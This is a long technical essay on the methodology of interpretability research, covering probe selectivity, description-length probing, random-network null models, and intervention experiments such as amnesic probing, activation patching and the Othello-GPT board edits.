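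Pimentel and colleagues object that control tasks with random tags don't resemble language, since "love" would have to be always a noun or always a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a more serious problem. Its method, which probes a model through a prompt, scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. Selectivity therefore ranked it as the worst of the probes compared, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. A random tag depends on the word's identity, which the representation carries, so a high control score may be due to the representation as much as to the probe.

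Hewitt and Liang's figures support this objection. The same linear probe had a selectivity of 26.0 on ELMo's first layer and 31.4 on its second, presumably because words are harder to identify from the second. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the layer, but it can still change a conclusion about layers. Accuracy on real tags was slightly higher on the first layer (97.2 against 96.6), and Hewitt and Liang point out that this may be because the probe can use word identity there, rather than because the first layer represents parts of speech better.

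### How much effort the score took

A bigger probe can improve accuracy, and a very simple one can learn almost nothing, so *Pareto Probing* (2020) treats high accuracy and low complexity as competing goals. Voita and Titov (2020) combine accuracy and complexity into one number in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*.

Suppose two people both have the activations, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and 0.074 bits when p is 0.95. But the receiver also needs the probe, and sending it takes bits too.

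One solution, the online code, avoids sending the probe at all. The sender transmits a small first batch of labels at full price. Both people then train identical probes on that batch and use them to encode the second batch, retrain on both batches to encode the third, and so on. With K possible labels and t₁ labels in the first batch, the total is

description length = t₁ log₂ K + the sum of −log₂ p over all later labels

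For example, a dataset might have 1,000 labels, each either "singular" or "plural". Each label takes 1 bit while the probe is undecided and about 0.074 bits once it is 95 per cent confident in the correct answer. If the probe reaches that confidence after 100 examples, the total is 100 + 900 × 0.074, or about 167 bits. If it stays undecided for the first 800, the total is about 815 bits. The two probes end up equally accurate, but the second needs eight times as many examples to get there.

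Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The training set had 950,028 labels, which would take about 5,100 kilobits to send without any probe.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
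| Second | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones. A word's vector is enough to determine its random tag, but not whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a particular sentence. The real tags nevertheless had the shorter description length, because the probe has to learn the random tags one word at a time. Voita and Titov tried ten probe sizes and shapes on this layer. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of them, but description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

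Their other method, the variational code, includes the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and prunes units that don't shorten the total description. On the word vectors, it kept 33 and 49 units in the two hidden layers for the real tags, and 214 and 137 for the random ones. The two codes therefore give consistent results, although one favors probes that learn from little data and the other favors small probes.

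Description length measures how easily a property can be decoded, which makes it more informative than a single accuracy figure. It doesn't reveal whether a probe has learned a simple wrong rule, such as following the nearest noun, because that rule also gives a short code. Total code length also grows with the number of labels, so totals are only comparable on the same data.

### Networks that have learned nothing

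Showing that training put a property into a network requires a different comparison, with an untrained network. Zhang and Bowman compared recurrent networks trained on translation, language modelling and other tasks with recurrent networks whose weights were still random. Recurrent networks process a sentence one word at a time and keep a running summary of it. Besides part-of-speech tags, the probes predicted supertags, a set of 1,327 labels that describe how a word combines with its neighbours. The table gives the accuracy of the best trained and untrained networks when the probes used layers above the word vectors.

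| Task and share of probe's training data | Trained | Untrained | Most frequent tag for each word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, 100% | 97.0 | 93.8 | 89.9 |
| Parts of speech, 1% | 94.8 | 74.5 | 81.8 |
| Supertags, 100% | 93.1 | 85.4 | 71.6 |
| Supertags, 1% | 83.9 | 62.0 | 62.3 |

When probes were trained on all the data, the untrained network came within about three points of the best of the trained networks on parts of speech, but with one per cent of the data it did worse than a word list. Zhang and Bowman suspected that random layers mix information about the words in a sentence without losing it, so a probe with enough examples can memorise which combinations of words go with which tags. They tested this by training probes to identify a neighbouring word from the activation at a given word, and the untrained networks beat every trained one.

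Training therefore makes some information harder to recover and other information easier. The probe scored 93.8 per cent on an untrained network because the network's representations still encode which words were in the input, and the probe, not the network, learned the words' parts of speech from about 50,000 sentences.

Voita and Titov found the same pattern with a version of ELMo that kept its trained word vectors but had random weights above them. For labelling phrases as noun phrases, verb phrases and so on, probes were right 86.4 per cent of the time on the trained first layer and 77.6 per cent on the random one. The code length was 1,149 kilobits for the word vectors alone, 1,081 for the random layer and 570 for the trained layer, so the random layer made the labels only slightly easier to learn, while the trained layer halved the code length.

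### The salmon and the random BERT

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis, run without correcting for multiple comparisons, found small regions of its brain that predicted the emotional content of the pictures. Testing 10,000 voxels at the usual 5 per cent threshold should produce about 500 false positives, even in a brain with no activity.

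*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for explaining neural networks have the same weakness. Its first example is a BERT with entirely random weights, given 300 positive or negative sentences from film reviews. For each layer, the analysis averaged the activations over each sentence, found the directions in which these averages varied most, and tested each direction for a correlation with sentiment. Many directions correlated significantly at the 5 per cent level. A probe trained on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than chance.

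According to the paper, the correlations should disappear after a correction for multiple comparisons. The probe's success may persist, because averaged random activations still retain a trace of words such as "terrible" and "wonderful". With enough reviews, a probe will detect that trace, and no correction will remove it because it is real, even though it is unrelated to what BERT learned.

The paper's appendix proposes a test for such cases. A researcher trains the probe on the real network, then trains the same kind of probe on B copies of the network with new random weights, and calculates

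p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If none of 100 random copies matches the real network, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. With 20 copies, p can still be as low as 0.048. The appendix applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random copies for each.

In the sentiment task, which used 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT easily beat guessing, but no layer's results were statistically distinguishable from those of the random copies. In the part-of-speech task, which used 500 sentences, only the middle layers' results were distinguishable. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160m's activations on their names. Here the random copies kept the trained word vectors, and a probe on these vectors alone explained about 45 per cent of the variance in location. In the random copies, this figure fell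 to about 38 per cent by the last layer. Probes on the trained layers did slightly better than probes on the random ones, and by the last layer the difference was about 25 times the spread of the random results.

These results show why the first two of the five claims need different evidence. Sentiment is decodable from BERT if a probe beats guessing. For evidence that training made it decodable, the probe must also do better on BERT than on the random copies, and these results don't establish that it does. Training may still have contributed, because 1,000 sentences may be too few to show a modest effect and the results for the later layers were trending upwards.

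The test can give false positives if a researcher runs it on all 12 of BERT's layers and reports only the best result. The simplest correction divides the significance threshold by the number of layers, which gives 0.05/12, or about 0.004. A test with 100 random copies can't produce a p-value that low, and at least 239 copies would be needed. An alternative that takes less compute is to use the best score over all layers as the test statistic, calculated the same way for every random copy.

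The paper distinguishes four failure modes, any of which can affect a probe for grammatical number. Estimation error means the result would change with another sample of sentences or another random seed, or the researcher did not correct for multiple comparisons. Misspecification means even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as when a network encodes number in a way that no linear probe can capture. Non-identifiability means incompatible explanations fit equally well, such as "plural subject" and "takes 'are'" on sentences where the two always coincide. The fourth is a mismatch between what the researcher measured and what the researcher claims, such as claiming that the network computes number because a probe can decode it.

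According to the paper, ordinary statistics addresses estimation error, and null models address much of the mismatch between measurement and claim. This seems to overstate what null models can do. Comparing BERT with a random network can correct the claim that training put grammatical number into BERT, but it can't show whether BERT uses it. The paper considers non-identifiability the deepest failure mode. It affects the fourth claim, that a state represents a particular property rather than a closely related one. Drawing more random networks can't help there, because both descriptions beat the null model by the same margin.

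### Choosing a stricter null model

A random network preserves much of its input, so it is an imperfect substitute for a network without the property. If a probe does no better on a trained layer than on the random network, the property may still be present in both. If it does better on the trained layer, the reason may be that full randomisation also destroyed the word vectors, in which case the improvement does not come from the layers above them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that a fully randomised network is an easy baseline to beat, and lists several alternatives.

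Researchers can keep the trained word vectors and randomise the layers above, as in the experiment on places, to see what the trained layers add to the word vectors. They can also randomise a single block of layers to find out whether that block matters. Both tests take little compute because they don't require retraining the network.

Shuffling the labels takes even less compute, but it tests only whether the activations have any relation to the labels. Another suggested control, randomly rotating a layer's activations, doesn't work for linear probes. If R is the rotation, the weights Rw give the same scores on the rotated activations as w gave on the originals, so the null model always performs as well as the real one. Rotation is useful only for testing claims about individual numbers in the activation.

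Versions of the network saved during training are better for testing the claim that training put the property there. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, trained probes for 12 properties on 19 saved versions of two Pythia models, from the first training step to the last. They tracked selectivity instead of raw accuracy, to discount what a probe could get by memorising words. They also measured how sensitive the model's prediction error was to changes along the directions the probe used, compared with random directions and those of a control probe. This sensitivity peaked before selectivity rose fastest for 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 in the larger. One would expect this order if training the model to predict the next word produced the decodable structure, although timing alone doesn't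 prove it.

### Reporting one result

Suppose a researcher wants to report that BERT's sixth layer encodes the subject's number at a blanked-out verb, and that training is responsible. "The probe was 95 per cent accurate" would be a poor summary, because it gives no idea of what a network without the structure would have scored. With invented figures, a better report might run like this:

- The probe was linear, and the researcher chose the sixth layer before seeing any scores. It was trained on 5,000 sentences and tested on 1,000 others, in all of which the subject and the nearest noun differed in number. It was right 90 per cent of the time.
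- The same kind of probe, trained and tested on the same sentences, averaged 62 per cent on 99 copies of BERT with trained word vectors and random layers above. The best copy reached 67 per cent.
- The advantage over the null model was therefore 28 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of 25 to 31, and p = 1/100.

The interval comes from resampling the test sentences many times and recalculating the difference each time. It doesn't account for variation due to the choice of training sentences, so the researcher should also retrain the probe on other sentences and report how much the difference changes.

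A report of such a result should give the advantage in percentage points first. In the experiment on places, a small gain in accuracy was 25 times the random spread because the random copies hardly differed from one another. The advantage also depends on the size of the probe's training set. In Zhang and Bowman's experiment, the trained network's lead on supertags was 8 points with all the data and 22 points with 1% of it, so giving only one of these figures would mislead. The report should end with the claim that the result supports. Here, the result shows that training made the subject's number easier to decode, but not that BERT needs the number for anything.

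### Information the task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested a common assumption among researchers, that a network wouldn't keep information it had no use for. They made a property useless for a task, then probed for it anyway. Their networks learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. To make tense useless, they kept only the 69,652 sentence pairs, out of 392,702, in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it couldn't help a network choose between the three answers. They built similar datasets in which every subject was singular (102,452 pairs) or every object was (43,178 pairs).

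For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally large random samples of the full dataset. They then probed both sets of networks with new sentences in which the property did vary, a test on which guessing would have scored 50 per cent. The words that carried the property in the test sentences never appeared in the probe's training sentences, so the probe couldn't succeed by memorising them.

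Probes detected each property almost as accurately when training gave the network no reason to encode it. For a recurrent network that averages its activations over the sentence, the probe detected tense with 82.9 per cent accuracy after ordinary training and 82.8 per cent after training on past-tense pairs only. The corresponding accuracies were 79.5 and 78.8 per cent for the subject's number, and 76.1 and 75.5 per cent for the object's number. The other networks gave similar results, and the largest drop was 2.6 points.

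Much of the information came from the word vectors, which had already been trained in another system. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors and trained on the full dataset, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent, and on the subject's number from 76.5 to 67.7. Researchers who claim that training put a property there therefore need to specify whether they mean the earlier training of the word vectors or the network's training on the task. Even with word vectors trained from scratch, the networks encoded properties that the task didn't require. In a further test on artificial data, they did so even when the property was random noise.

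The "singular" data probably included some plural subjects, because the program that sorted the sentences by tense and number agreed with an established dataset's labels only 88 to 89 per cent of the time. The probes had a hidden layer of 200 units, so they weren't linear. The networks were also much simpler than current language models. This design would be difficult to repeat with current models, because almost every grammatical property is of some use in predicting the next word of ordinary text, and it would be hard to find enough text in which number never varies.

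More recent work suggests that current models also hold decodable information when they aren't using it. In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) had the language model Ministral 3 8B Reasoning evaluate nested logical expressions such as "(True and False) or (True xor True)" and write out each intermediate result. At each step they trained linear probes for the intermediate results. They also calculated manifold capacity, a measure that requires no trained probe. It is high if a flat boundary can still separate the activations for "true" and "false" after they are projected onto a few random dimensions.

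The capacity for an intermediate result rose sharply just before the model wrote that result, fell, and rose again when the result was needed for the next level of the expression. Probe accuracy stayed high long after the first peak. Chun and colleagues conclude that information can be retrievable without being prepared for use. If they are right, a probe's success at a given moment doesn't show that the network is using the information then, even when it uses it later.

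Ravichander and colleagues' result removes an argument for the third claim, that later computation uses the property. It doesn't show that their networks didn't use tense or number, because the subject's number might influence a network's answers even though this never helped in training. To find out whether a particular network uses the information, researchers have to change or remove it while the network runs, as amnesic probing does, and see whether the output changes.

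## Intervention experiments: does the network use what the probe finds?

Changing an activation while the network runs and comparing the outputs gives researchers evidence that no probe's score can provide. The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides causal questions into three levels. The first is association, or whether two things go together. The second is intervention, or whether changing one would change the other. The third is counterfactual, or whether a particular case that has already happened would have turned out differently if something about it had been different. Evidence at one level doesn't settle questions at a higher one.

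In the position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply these levels to research on language model internals. Their example is refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. Some users try to get round refusals with specially written prompts called jailbreaks.

| Level | Question about refusal | What a "yes" supports | What it doesn't support |
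|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations at this layer predict whether the model refuses? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | The model represents or computes refusal here |
| Intervention | Does replacing these activations change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
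| Counterfactual | On one prompt where the model complied, would a certain change to the activations have made it refuse? | The change would have produced a refusal in that run | The same change would work on other prompts |

A probe provides evidence only of association. A probe on one layer might predict refusal well because an earlier layer encodes something else, such as a hostile tone, that affects both this layer's activations and the refusal. Replacing this layer's activations would then have no effect on whether the model refuses.

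Researchers disagree about whether experiments on networks can answer counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened in a particular run if something had been different. Joshi and colleagues say that this requires a model of the unobserved factors behind the run, so that the researcher can hold them fixed. Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, reply in effect that networks are a special case. A researcher can run the same prompt through the same network again with one activation changed, whereas a doctor can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it. Tao and colleagues seem to be right about questions that concern only activations, because nothing affects a run except the prompt, the weights and any random numbers used to choose the output. Joshi and colleagues' caution applies once the question contains a concept.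 A researcher can't test whether the model would have refused "if it had thought the request harmful" without first deciding which activations amount to thinking so, and rerunning the network doesn't show which ones do.

Joshi and colleagues also used a language model, with some human checking, to classify 186 claims from 50 papers on the internals of networks. The wording of 53.5 per cent could suggest a stronger kind of claim than the method supported, for example when a paper reported a probe's success by saying that a model "encodes" something. The classification treats "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, although many researchers mean only "decodable". Excluding claims that depend on conventional phrases like this lowers the share to 47 per cent. As Joshi and colleagues acknowledge, the figures measure how easily the wording could mislead readers, not how many findings are wrong.

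### Removing, steering and patching

The earlier two-number example shows what the main interventions do. There, a probe with weights w = (1, −1) separates h = (2, 1) from h = (1, 2), but the next layer uses only the sum of the two numbers in h.

Removal subtracts the part of the activation that lies along the probe's weights:

h′ = h − [(w·h) / (w·w)] w

For (2, 1), w·h is 1 and w·w is 2, so the result is (2, 1) − ½(1, −1) = (1.5, 1.5). The activation (1, 2) also becomes (1.5, 1.5), so the probe can no longer distinguish the two. But the coordinates still sum to 3, so the output doesn't change, which shows that the network wasn't using this direction.

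After the first probe's direction is removed from an activation of 768 numbers, a new probe can often find the property along another direction. Iterative nullspace projection therefore trains a second probe on what remains, removes its direction too, and repeats this until linear probes do no better than guessing. The older approach switched off individual units. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, explain that its results are hard to interpret because networks spread a property over many units and use each unit for several properties.

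Steering adds a multiple of some direction v to the activation:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the steering. If later layers read the activation through a weighted sum r·h, steering changes that sum by α(r·v). In the example, r is (1, 1) and r·w is zero, so steering along the probe's weights doesn't affect the output, however large α is. An accurate probe can therefore give a useless steering direction. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues as a case where a probe was accurate but steering along its direction didn't reliably change behaviour. Even when steering works, it may work through a correlated property such as sentence length, as in the example based on Haufe's work.

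Millière and Buckner describe a 2021 experiment in which Ravfogel and colleagues combined removal and steering in BERT. The experiment used sentences like "The farmer that the clerks like [blank] many people". The blank is outside the relative clause "that the clerks like", so the verb must agree with "farmer". The researchers used probes to find the directions that distinguish words inside relative clauses from words outside them. They then moved the blank's activation along these directions to mark it as inside or outside the clause. If BERT uses this information for agreement, marking the blank as inside should cause more errors and marking it as outside fewer. Millière and Buckner take this pattern as evidence of use. It is better evidence than a general decline in accuracy, which almost any damage could produce.

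Activation patching copies values from one run of the network into another. In an example from Millière and Buckner, a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and the researcher saves its activations. The model then completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin". The researcher reruns the Germany prompt, replacing one component's activation with the one saved from the France prompt. If the answer becomes "Paris", that component carries something that affects the answer. Patching doesn't need a probe, and it inserts values that the network itself produced. However, the inserted activation contains every difference between the two runs at that component, so the experiment alone doesn't show which difference changed the answer.

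### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed six properties from BERT's final activations and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions as they had for each property. In a second control, they gave the model the correct labels for the removed property and retrained its last step. If accuracy recovered, losing that property was enough to explain the drop.

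The table gives their results for words that BERT could see in the sentence. BERT got 94 per cent of them right when nothing was removed.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Always guessing the commonest label (%) | Directions removed, of 768 | Words right after removal (%) | Words right after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
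| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Parts of speech provide the clearest evidence that the network uses what the probe finds. Removing the 12-tag version of these labels lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 percentage points, while removing as many random directions lowered it by about 4, and restoring the labels brought accuracy back to 97 per cent. Phrase boundaries were easy to decode, but removing them made BERT's predictions slightly better. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them by the last one. Joshi and colleagues misreport this experiment as showing that removing part-of-speech information had minimal effect on BERT, which was true only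 of phrase boundaries.

The drop from 94 to 7 per cent for grammatical relations, such as subject and object, is much weaker evidence than it appears. The procedure removed 738 of the 768 directions, and removing 738 random ones did almost as much harm. When Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment on blanked-out words, the task BERT was trained on, both kinds of removal reduced accuracy from 57 to 4.7 per cent. By their own rule, this is no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations. Phrase boundaries did matter slightly on this task. Removing them lowered accuracy by about 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions.

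The study is best known for concluding that a probe's accuracy doesn't correlate with a property's importance to the model. The rank correlation between the two had a magnitude of only about 0.09 (p = 0.871). But with six properties, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so the study could easily have missed a fairly strong relationship. Raw accuracy is also misleading here, because always guessing the most common label already gets 86 per cent of the name types right. When the properties are ranked by how much the probe improves on such guessing, the table's figures give a correlation of 0.77 with the loss in word prediction. This isn't good evidence of a relationship either, since properties with many labels tend to leave more room for improvement and also have more directions removed. The phrase boundary result better supports the general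 point that decodability doesn't guarantee use, because a single property that is decodable but unused at some layer is enough to show it.

Removing a property from a representation guarantees only that linear probes can no longer detect it. Later nonlinear layers in the network might still recover it from what is left.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so someone who has only a list of moves must work through the game to know which colour is on each square.

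In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million lists of moves from randomly played legal games of Othello. The model received only the names of squares, without the rules or the board. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before. To test whether the model had memorised the games, Li and colleagues trained another copy after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on the removed games was 0.02 per cent.

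They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4 per cent of the time, not much better than the 27 to 29 per cent error on a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7 per cent on the trained network but only to about 25 per cent on the random one. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, calls this evidence suggestive but far from conclusive, because a flexible enough probe could extract the moves from the activations and compute the board state from them.

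*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) mostly removed that worry by using the "mine" and "yours" labels mentioned earlier. With these labels, linear probes reached 99.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 61.8 per cent for always choosing a square's most likely state at that point in the game.

Neither result shows that Othello-GPT uses the board to choose its moves. To test this, Li and colleagues took partly played games and edited the activations until their nonlinear probe reported one square differently, for instance as black instead of white. The edit changes which moves are legal. If the model uses the board, its N most probable moves should be the N moves that are legal on the edited board, and each missing or wrongly included move counts as an error. Over 1,000 ordinary positions, the average number of errors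 fell from 2.68 without the edit to 0.12 with it. Over another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The impossible positions are the stronger test, because the model can't have learned in training which moves follow them.

Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding a probe's direction to the activation at each layer. Changing a disc's owner this way reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02. They also found how the network produces part of this information. Attention heads, which carry information from one position in a sequence to another, pass on which squares players have already used. In the first layer, the output of these heads for a move points almost opposite to the "empty" direction for that square, with an average similarity of −0.86 on a scale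 from −1 to 1. For empty squares, then, there is evidence about both the cause of the state and its effects, which together make up its functional role.

The edits also help show what the states represent. When an edit changes the state for a sentence's grammatical number, it can be unclear whether that state describes the subject or only makes the model produce a plural verb. But the consequences of editing a square depend on the rest of the board, and the model's moves matched those consequences nearly every time. It is hard to describe a state with these effects as anything other than a representation of who owns the square.

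Even so, the board isn't the only thing the model uses. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which probes could recover the whole board with the first layer at which the model's moves were all correct. From about halfway through a game, the moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common as the game went on. The model may have a simpler way to find legal moves when few squares are left. Edits to the board still changed the model's moves as intended when tested on 1,000 late positions, with an average of 0.11 errors, even though the model often didn't seem to need the board at that stage. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, which examines smaller Othello models, similarly concludes that they use the board only in certain layers and at certain points in a game.

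In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99 per cent accuracy in recovering the board without labelled examples, and similar board features across the models. This is evidence that many models learn to encode the board, but the case that a model uses this encoding still depends on the intervention experiments.

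### When decoding and use come apart

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found that probing and activation patching often give conflicting results in a 12-layer vision transformer. The network was trained to count between one and ten black shapes on a grid, and after training it counted perfectly. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and keeps an activation for each. It also keeps one extra activation, the CLS token, which gathers information from the whole image. The network takes its final answer from this token.

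Huang and Chang paired an image of two objects with a copy that lacked one of them. They patched activations between the model's runs on the two images at each layer. They also trained linear probes to predict the total count from a single object patch or from the CLS token.

| Layers | Count decodable from an object patch? | Does patching the object patch change the answer? | Count decodable from the CLS token? | Does patching the CLS token change the answer? |
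|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Poorly | Yes, if it adds or deletes an object | Poorly | No |
| Middle | Weakly | Yes | Above 90% | No |
| Final | Above 90% | No | About 90% or more | Yes |

Surprisingly, patching the square's activation in the middle layers changed the answer from one to two, even though the same square was present in both images. The activation must have contained something about the other object. But when the source image had three objects and the target had one, patching the shared object raised the answer from one to two and never to three, so the activation didn't contain an exact total. Huang and Chang tested 20 pairs of images and found the same general pattern.

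Their probes may have underestimated how decodable the count is in the middle layers. They were trained on 750 of the dataset's 1,000 images, and the activations have 768 dimensions. Cover's theorem implies that a linear probe with so few examples can easily learn accidental patterns. Probes on the final layers reached 90 per cent with the same amount of data, so the count is certainly easier to decode there, but a larger dataset might narrow the difference.

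Patching also has no effect in two places where the count is decodable, but the two results mean different things. In the last layer, nothing further passes from the object patches to the CLS token, so the count in those patches can't affect the answer. The CLS token in the middle layers still feeds into the answer, but Huang and Chang suggest that later layers keep writing new information into it, which would overwrite the patched-in count. In that case, the result shows only that the count arriving later from the object patches overrides the one stored in the CLS token, not that the network ignores the stored count.

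Tao and colleagues combined probes with patching in a way that avoids some of these problems. They gave language models a few examples of a task, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, with the answers "true" and "false". In other prompts, they replaced these labels with arbitrary words such as "cat" and "dog", and the models could still do the task. The probe results suggested that the models compute the answer before they select the word for it.

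To test this, Tao and colleagues took a "true/false" prompt whose answer was "true" and copied the activation at its last token into a "cat/dog" prompt whose answer was "dog". In Google's Gemma-7B, patching any of the first 17 layers usually left the answer as "dog". Patching layers 18 to 20 changed it to "cat" at least 70 per cent of the time in nearly all settings. Patching later layers increasingly changed it to "true". "Cat" wasn't a label in the first prompt and was the wrong answer to the second, so the model could produce it only by combining the first prompt's answer with the second prompt's labels. The activation at layers 18 to 20 must therefore encode the answer independently of the word for it. A probe trained only on "true/false" prompts couldn't have distinguished the two.

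### Routes the network doesn't normally use

Intervening on a direction can change the output as expected even if the network never uses that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this can happen when researchers patch only part of an activation, such as its component along one direction. The patch may activate what they call a "dormant parallel pathway".

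For example, suppose the activation is (1, 0) for plural subjects and (−1, 0) for singular ones. Later layers ignore the first component. They would respond to a nonzero second component, but it is zero for every real sentence, and the network uses something else to determine whether the subject is plural. Copying the whole activation from a plural sentence into a singular one changes (−1, 0) to (1, 0), which has no effect.

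Now suppose that a researcher patches only the component along the direction (1, 1). The two activations split up as follows:

singular: (−1, 0) = −½(1, 1) + (−½, ½)

plural: (1, 0) = ½(1, 1) + (½, −½)

The patch keeps the singular sentence's remainder and inserts the plural sentence's component:

½(1, 1) + (−½, ½) = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1, which never happens in normal operation, and the later layers produce a plural verb. The patch worked by combining the first number, which varies with the property but has no effect on the verb, with the second, which affects the verb but normally never varies.

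Researchers are likely to come across such directions when they search for the one with the largest effect. Let Δ be the difference between the two activations, r the weights that later layers apply to activations, and v a direction of length 1. Patching the whole activation changes the weighted sum by r·Δ, while patching along v changes it by (v·Δ)(v·r). In the example, r·Δ is zero, but (v·Δ)(v·r) is 1 for the direction used. No other direction gives a higher value, so the search would find this one.

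Makelov and colleagues discuss what further evidence would make patching along directions trustworthy. The example suggests patching the whole activation as well, as a check. If patching the whole activation has no effect but patching part of it does, that part is probably working through a dormant route. This may not matter to someone who only wants to control the network, since the verb changes either way. Joshi and colleagues similarly say that steering finds something that can be used to control the model's behaviour, but that this need not be a variable the model itself computes with.

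The Othello edits added directions to activations, so they too could have worked through dormant routes. This is unlikely, because a dormant route would have to contain the rules for legal moves in positions absent from the model's training data. Attention heads also write the "empty" direction in ordinary games, which is further evidence that this part of the board representation isn't dormant.

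### Routes that conceal each other

The opposite error is to conclude that a network doesn't use a state because removing it has no effect. Suppose a model predicts a plural verb if either of two components marks the subject as plural, and normally both do. Removing only one component doesn't change the prediction, so a researcher who tests them separately will conclude that the model uses neither.

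Patching in both directions tests whether a component is sufficient to change the output and whether it is necessary. Suppose two components can each make the verb plural. Copying the first component's activation from a plural sentence into a singular one makes the verb plural, so that component is sufficient. Copying its activation from a singular sentence into a plural one leaves the verb plural, because the second component still marks the subject as plural, so the first isn't necessary. Joshi and colleagues recommend running both tests, since researchers often report a successful patch as if they had found the only mechanism for a behaviour.

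Networks can also compensate for damage as they run. Neel Nanda and co-authors studied attention heads that reduce a model's confidence in a word when earlier components too strongly favour repeating it from the text. If a researcher disables the earlier component, the later heads have nothing to reduce, so the output changes less than the component's normal contribution would suggest. This mechanism explained 39 per cent of such "self-repair" in one narrow task, and other mechanisms also contributed.

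Li and colleagues found something similar in Othello-GPT. In a case they illustrate, they changed the colour of one disc at a middle layer, and by the next layer the activations again indicated the original colour. Later layers can still use unedited activations from earlier moves. The disc kept its new colour only when they repeated the edit at several layers. A researcher who had edited a single layer might have concluded that the board representation has little influence on the model's moves. This objection applies less to the null result for phrase boundaries in BERT, because Elazar and colleagues edited the final activations, and little computation remains after that point to compensate for the edit. For the same reason, their conclusion covers only the last step of the prediction.

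### How much freedom should the mapping have?

Some researchers test a whole algorithm instead of a single property. They might propose that a network stores the subject's number in one variable and the verb's tense in another, and combines them. To test this, they choose a reversible mapping that turns each activation into a list with a slot for number, a slot for tense and slots for everything else. They copy the number slot from one sentence's list to another's, turn the altered list back into an activation, and run the rest of the network. If the verb changes as the algorithm predicts, they say the network and the algorithm are aligned.

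The test's result depends on which mappings the researcher allows. An altered list may not correspond to any activation that the network produces on a real sentence, so an unrestricted mapping can turn it into whichever activation leads the later layers to the predicted verb. The mapping then works like a look-up table and computes the algorithm's answer itself. Sutter and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers can find successful alignments even in random networks if they don't restrict the mapping. Overly powerful probes raise the same problem.

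One reply is to allow only linear mappings, but this assumes that the network stores its variables along directions. If it doesn't, a linear mapping may fail even though the network implements the algorithm. Researchers can also test the mapping on sentences that weren't used to choose it, and fit the same kind of mapping to a random network as a null model. These checks measure how much of the success is due to the mapping, but they don't determine which mappings are reasonable.

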